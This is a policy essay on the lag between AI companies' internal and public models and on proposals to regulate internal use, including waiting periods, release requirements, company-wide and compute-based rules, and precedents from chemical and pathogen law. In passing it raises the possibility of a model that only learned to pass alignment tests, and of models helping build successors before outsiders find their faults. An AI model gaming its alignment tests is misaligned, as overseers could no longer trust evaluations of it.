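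Researchers can't measure how far public models lag behind internal ones by waiting for a public model to prove the same theorem, because future models may have been trained on the proof. They could instead test models trained before the proof appeared, or use a different unsolved problem of similar difficulty.

Mills's sources describe the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as "far more powerful" than the public ones, which sounds like more than a two-month gap. The sources may be thinking of models newer than Model 4, or of abilities that benchmarks with clear answers miss. Two months may also feel like a lot to people who use the models every day, since the tasks models can complete now become about one and a half times as long in that time. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

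### Strategy or ordinary preparation

A two-month gap might simply be the time needed to prepare a model for customers. Outside testing accounts for little of it. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days (METR, 2026). Its observations on Mythos 5.2 were ready almost seven weeks before the launch, so Anthropic was not waiting for them.

METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought it would need to develop more hard tasks to find one, which would have taken more time. If companies wanted a thorough answer from evaluators before every release, the gap between internal and public models would be longer than it is.

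Most of the preparation happens inside the company. Anthropic probably kept improving Mythos 5.2 after September, since METR had examined a version that it labels an early snapshot in its chart. If so, staff were using an unfinished product, and Anthropic spent some of the seven weeks improving it. The company also had to build and test the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos.

Governments caused some of the delay in public releases in 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites American export controls that held up Claude Fable, and government restrictions on the public release of GPT-5.6. When officials kept a model from customers, the gap between internal and public models doesn't show what the company would have chosen.

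If the strategic explanation is right, companies should wait longer to release their models as those models become more useful for research. In 2025, AI Frontiers expected the gap to widen for this reason, and Stix and colleagues thought some systems might stay internal "for the entirety of their service period". Models became far more useful for research in 2026, yet Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 around the start of September, Opus 5.5 later that month and Mythos 5.2 in early November. OpenAI put Astra on general sale in the same period. A company determined to protect a research lead would not have sold so many strong models so quickly.

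A company that releases models often could still be delaying them deliberately, selling each one two months after its staff get it. But it would gain little from such a short lead while losing two months of sales on each model, and ordinary preparation for release explains most of the delay. Anthropic may have gained little even from its decision not to release Model 2. If dprkay is right that Model 2 was a version of a model already on sale, Anthropic withheld about three weeks of progress.

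The evidence that companies delay releases for strategic reasons would be stronger if a company finished a model's safeguards and then kept it in-house for several more months. Mills describes a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. Stopping could have a much larger effect than any delay so far. If a company stopped releasing models but kept developing them at the current pace, after a year its staff would have a model that could handle tasks more than ten times as long as the public's model could.

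## Proposals to regulate internal use and the case against them

A law can weaken the incentive to keep a model in-house by applying the same duties to internal use as to release, so that a company can't avoid compliance costs by withholding the model. It can also restrict how a company uses an unreleased model, which makes the model less valuable to the company. Restrictions on use are likely to have more effect, because a better research tool is worth far more to a frontier developer than the cost of compliance.

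Both approaches depart from the usual practice of testing a product just before sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that such tests suit cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer, but that many AI companies had built their own safety policies around this kind of testing. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* objected that this practice puts the first formal safety check after the product already exists.

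### A waiting period before research use

Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help build its successor. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

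Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Fourteen days is much longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic held before staff began using Mythos Preview. But METR's outside testing of Mythos 5.1 took ten business days, so a company that finished such tests before any internal use would lose little extra time under the 14-day version.

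Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much waiting periods would slow AI progress. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. On average, each of the first 14 days of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay, and each of the next 46 adds about 1.9.

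Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He generously assumed that every small improvement to a model would have to wait. He estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model pushes full automation back by only two or three days, since the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project and used its forecasting model too, so the two estimates don't confirm each other.

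Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler estimate. If six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that AI by 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each wait. He thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait whatever its rivals do. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and all of these estimates are far shorter than that.

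The wait slows a company's research whether or not it sells the model, so it affects the release decision only indirectly. While staff can't use the new model for research, selling it is the main way to earn money from it. In the earlier example of a hypothetical company that held its model back, release would have brought in an extra $400 million a month. But it would have cost the company $290 million in research, $100 million in rivals' gains and $20 million in compliance and release work, leaving it $10 million a month worse off.

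Now suppose the chips are worth $290 million to researchers who have the new model, but only $250 million to researchers who have the old one. The company then gains $30 million a month from release during the wait and again loses $10 million a month afterwards. If the model stays current for six months, a 60-day wait makes release worth $20 million overall, so the company sells. With a 14-day wait, the company would still lose $41 million from release.

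A company could evade the rule by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last. If the rule's time limit starts only when training ends, the company could keep training a model for months and use unfinished versions in the meantime. It could also exploit the exemption for safety and security work, since a tool that catches errors in a training run also makes the next model better.

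An inspector would have to check which model did which piece of research. The company's logs could show this, but the inspector would need to be inside the company to tell whether they were complete. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Amodei wants either a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation to audit companies, alongside embedded evaluators.

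Two of Amodei's other proposals would more directly reduce the legal advantage of keeping models internal. Companies would have to assess a model's risks each time they began training it or deploying it internally, and the government could block internal use as well as release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by contrast, would let a company that expected its model to fail a government test keep using it internally.

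### Making release a condition of research use

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the model to be publicly available throughout, so companies couldn't use a model to help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton proposes a simpler rule that companies may use only publicly released models for internal research. He doesn't think this would slow AI enough by itself, but he expects it to leave companies' revenue largely intact.

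Mythos Preview shows how much these rules differ. Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February 2026. Counting from that day, a 14-day wait would have kept it out of AI research until 10 March, and a 90-day wait until 25 May. Under Brinton's rule the date would have been 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale. Patel's amendment would have pushed it back to 7 September. (Patel uses these models as his own example and counts Fable as the public version of Mythos.)

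Under either rule, a company that never releases a model can never use it for AI research. This changes the payoff far more than a delay does. Suppose releasing the model would take a quarter of the hypothetical company's research chips. Its research would then be worth a total of $1,160 million a month with the new model and $1,000 million with the old one, so not releasing the model would cost it $160 million a month in research.

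| Rule | Gain from releasing the model, over six months ($ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | −60 | Hold back |
| 14-day wait | −41 | Hold back |
| 60-day wait | +20 | Release |
| 90-day wait | +60 | Release |
| Research use only after 90 days of public release | +540 | Release |
| Research use only of released models, with no wait | +900 | Release |

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the model is ready to sell immediately, but the large difference between the last two rows and the rest doesn't depend on the exact figures. That difference is also a reason for caution, because a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake might release a model before its safeguards were ready.

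A company could most easily evade either rule with a token release. Patel would let companies add safeguards to the public version and even make it refuse to help with advanced machine-learning research. A company could go further and sell a version so expensive or so heavily filtered that hardly anyone used it, while its staff used the full one. A law would have to specify how similar the two versions must be, and an evaluator could check by giving both the same tests. These rules are easier to police than a waiting period inside the company because anyone can confirm that a model is on sale, but outsiders still couldn't see which model the company's researchers were using.

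Anthropic's current policy allows what Patel wants to forbid. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh, the pause will last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. During the pause, the 14-day rule allows staff to use an unreleased model for research from the fifteenth day. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so it is restricting its own staff to some extent too.

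### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a law that would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power, whether or not it releases its systems. They expect this to cover the few companies at the frontier, five to ten in the United States by their count. A company's duties under the law would cover its activities as a whole, including how it protects secret research methods and whether it watches for sabotage by its own staff. They leave open how strict these duties should be.

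A company above the threshold would have the same duties whether or not it sold its models, so it would no longer have a legal reason to hold a model back, though any commercial reasons would remain. The hypothetical company would still keep its model in-house, because legal duties were only a small part of its costs, but a regulator would know about the model.

A spending test would also cover companies like Safe Superintelligence, which can escape California's main duties because it sells nothing. It still has to pay for chips and researchers, and the test would count that spending.

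A company could evade the law by spreading its spending across subsidiaries or by paying a small outside laboratory to run its most sensitive experiments. Legislators could respond by counting the spending of related companies and contractors together. Accountants could verify that spending without seeing a model, but checking that the company was meeting its legal duties would take people with technical knowledge and access to its systems.

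Liability for harm also applies whether or not the company has released the model involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that stronger liability would delay public releases without affecting internal use, on the grounds that internal use does no direct harm. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, but most of the harm people fear from internal use would come later, through the models it helps to build, and lawsuits are a poor remedy for that kind of harm.

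### Triggers based on function or computing power

Kwon and Casper suggest two other replacements for release as the trigger: what a system does, or how much computing power it uses.

A functional trigger might start a company's duties when a system first writes code for training another model. Charnock and colleagues' list of "privileged tasks" could serve as a starting point. The duties would apply to the use that makes an internal model valuable, so a company could avoid them only by giving up that use.

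A company might try to avoid regulation by redescribing the work. It could call an experiment a test, or have an engineer approve each step and argue that the system merely assists. An inspector would have to read samples of the system's work and judge whether people were really making the decisions, which they probably aren't if an engineer approves each step in two seconds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why a threshold based on the computing power used to train a single model can fail, even though computing power looks easier to measure. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Models of this kind also do better when they have more time to think, which uses computing power that a training threshold doesn't count.

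Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted. They also imagine a company using a large, regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then training a successor that falls below the threshold. This last case is the most serious problem for a law on internal use, because the research that the law was meant to cover could produce a model outside its scope.

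A limit on the total computing power a company uses for AI research would be harder to get around. Lifland prefers such a cap to Amodei's plan to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A cap would also favor release, because chips beyond it would have no research value and their obvious use would be serving customers. If release needed only those chips, the hypothetical company would gain $280 million a month by releasing its model.

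A company could still disguise research as sales, for instance by having a friendly customer run its experiments. Officials can count chips fairly reliably, but they would need access to the company's records to tell whether a computing job was run for a customer or a researcher.

### Chemicals, pesticides and pathogens

Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in other hazardous industries. American laws on new chemicals, pesticides and dangerous pathogens all cover some use before sale, but they differ in which uses they cover.

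The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical for a commercial purpose, which includes making it for the company's own use. The Act exempts small quantities made for research if a qualified person supervises the work and the company tells staff about the risks.

Pesticide law depends more on scale. A company generally needs an experimental use permit to test an unregistered pesticide outdoors on more than 10 acres of land, but it can usually run smaller trials without one.

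Pathogen law is the strictest because possessing a pathogen is enough to trigger regulation. A laboratory may not keep the Ebola virus until it has registered with the Federal Select Agent Program and the government has screened the people who will have access. Inspectors can visit even if the laboratory sells nothing.

Amodei's waiting period most resembles the chemical rule, and both last 90 days. The chemical rule delays commercial manufacture, while Amodei's delays only the use of a new model to improve future ones. A law can exempt research without exempting everything a company calls research if it limits the quantity and requires supervision, as the chemical rule does. The EU AI Act's research exemptions have no limit on scale.

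A limit on quantity is harder to enforce for AI than for field trials, because a company can go from one copy of a model to thousands within hours, while expanding a trial from 10 acres to 10,000 takes much longer. The nearest equivalents to a small field trial are probably a cap on computing power and isolation from other networks. Parekh reports that Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters.

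The pathogen rule suits models that would be dangerous if stolen, because that danger exists even when nobody is using the model. But while officials can list dangerous pathogens and test whether a sample is one of them, no such list exists for AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that people still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them.

### Where research ends and deployment begins

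Opponents of these rules can fairly argue that there is no clear boundary between research and deployment. Developers may use a model to generate data or find bugs while they are still training it. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and notes that AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. A strict rule could make companies report every minor experiment, while a loose one could let them describe months of real work as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess.

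Laws often set a rough cutoff on something continuous, as the 10-acre limit does. For AI, a workable cutoff might be the day most employees can use a model. Anthropic already gave METR those dates for its internal models. That cutoff would miss a small team using a model for sensitive work before anyone else had access, so a law would need to cover that case separately.

A rule that applies to the whole company avoids much of this problem because it can require safeguards both during and after training. That is the best argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, although somebody still has to decide which activities need the strictest controls.

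### Trade secrets

A detailed report on an internal model could help competitors build one, which is why Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment. A government office that held such reports from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Staff might also leave the regulator for a rival company.

One answer is for inspectors to examine the evidence at the company and publish only their conclusions. But the public would then have to take the inspectors' word, which Cotra thinks is not enough. It is hard to tell, for example, whether a model is well behaved or has only learned in training to pass the company's alignment tests. Amodei also wants auditors to stage simulated cyberattacks to see how well companies protect their models from theft, which would benefit the companies too.

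Much of the information the public needs would reveal little about how to build a model. A company could publish when staff got access to each model, how the model scored on standard tests, what kinds of work it did and which serious incidents it caused. Only inspectors would see training methods. This arrangement wouldn't fully satisfy Cotra, because some of the evidence about risk is in those methods.

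### Slower research

Restrictions on internal use would also delay useful work. A company's best model may be its best tool for finding security flaws or studying how models deceive people. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems during its recent delay, and Parekh reports that the company's models found a large share of them. A rule barring Anthropic's strongest model from that work might have left some of the issues unfixed for longer.

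Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work meets this objection but makes the rule easier to evade. An evaluator could limit evasion by approving exempt projects in advance and later checking whether their results were used to train a more capable model. Approval would have to be quick, because it adds paperwork to research that a regulator should want to encourage.

The waiting period would restrict only work on improving future AI models, so mathematicians and biologists at the company could use a new model immediately. A power to block internal deployment would restrict much more, and a slow or cautious agency could delay a harmless model for months. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

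### Rivals abroad

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a 60-day wait slowed American companies by 126 days and didn't slow Chinese ones, it would use up about 35% to 70% of a lead of that size. A 14-day wait would use up 10% to 20%.

The lead may be shorter in some fields. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the lead is only four months, a 126-day delay would eliminate it.

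These calculations probably overstate the loss. The 126 days would build up over several generations of models, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy if American progress slowed. The American government can also slow China down. Mowshowitz describes Amodei's answer as restraining China by other means and using part of the American lead to take precautions. Amodei supports tighter export controls to restrain China.

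Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. On this view, the foreign-rivals objection is a good reason not to rely on national law alone, but it is a poor argument against starting there, because American officials could hardly ask China to accept limits on internal use that they had not tried at home.

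The objection is stronger against Patel's and Brinton's rules than against Amodei's. Brinton expects the United States to keep its lead, but a rule that makes companies release their models gives foreign laboratories more to distil. If public models refused to do advanced machine-learning research, as Patel suggests, rivals would get less direct help, but they could still train on the models' answers to other questions.

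### The danger of forced release

The employees who spoke to Mills feared that some internal models might never be safe enough to sell. A rule that rewards release would pressure a company to sell them anyway, and it couldn't undo any help a model had already given to someone building a weapon.

Patel replies that his amendment wouldn't force a company to release anything. A company could keep a dangerous model in-house indefinitely as long as it didn't use the model to build a more capable one. AdamYedidia reasons that a company should take the lower-stakes risk of public release before the higher-stakes risk of letting the model improve itself.

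However, public release can be riskier than internal use. A model whose only danger is that it would help people who want to do harm may be safer with a small research team than on sale, but Patel's rule would treat it the same as one that nobody could control. A simple rule might still be worth that drawback, because companies will usually be more confident than outsiders that they can control their own models.

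*Beware delaying public deployment* gives the fullest account of how delaying release affects the different dangers, and tentatively argues against a delay unless the company also slows development and internal use.

| Issue | For delaying public release | Against delaying it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in the next few months | Fewer people can get help with weapons or hacking | Fewer defenders can use the model to prepare |
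| Misuse over several years | Defenders with early access could keep an advantage | A later release may bring a sudden jump in ability that society isn't ready for |
| Loss of control | A delay may be a first step towards slower development | The model can help build its successor before outsiders have found its faults |
| Concentration of power | Hostile groups can't use the model | One company has abilities that nobody else can match |
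| The race between companies | Rivals can't use or distil the model to catch up | The leading company can move further ahead out of sight |
| Public understanding | Companies have time to explain the model before people rely on it | Voters and officials don't see how capable AI has become |

The balance also depends on the kind of danger. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that biological weapons probably favour the attacker more than hacking does, but that a company can more easily make a model refuse biological requests without hindering defenders. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes more sense for hacking, where they need the same abilities as attackers. Limited access probably provides few of the benefits of a full release, since the public and most researchers still can't see what the model does.

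A law could combine the two by letting Patel's 90 days begin with a limited release if the company also gave independent safety researchers access and published the results of standard tests. That would reduce the pressure to sell a model too early. It would also make it easier for a company to choose friendly testers, so the regulator would have to decide who got access.
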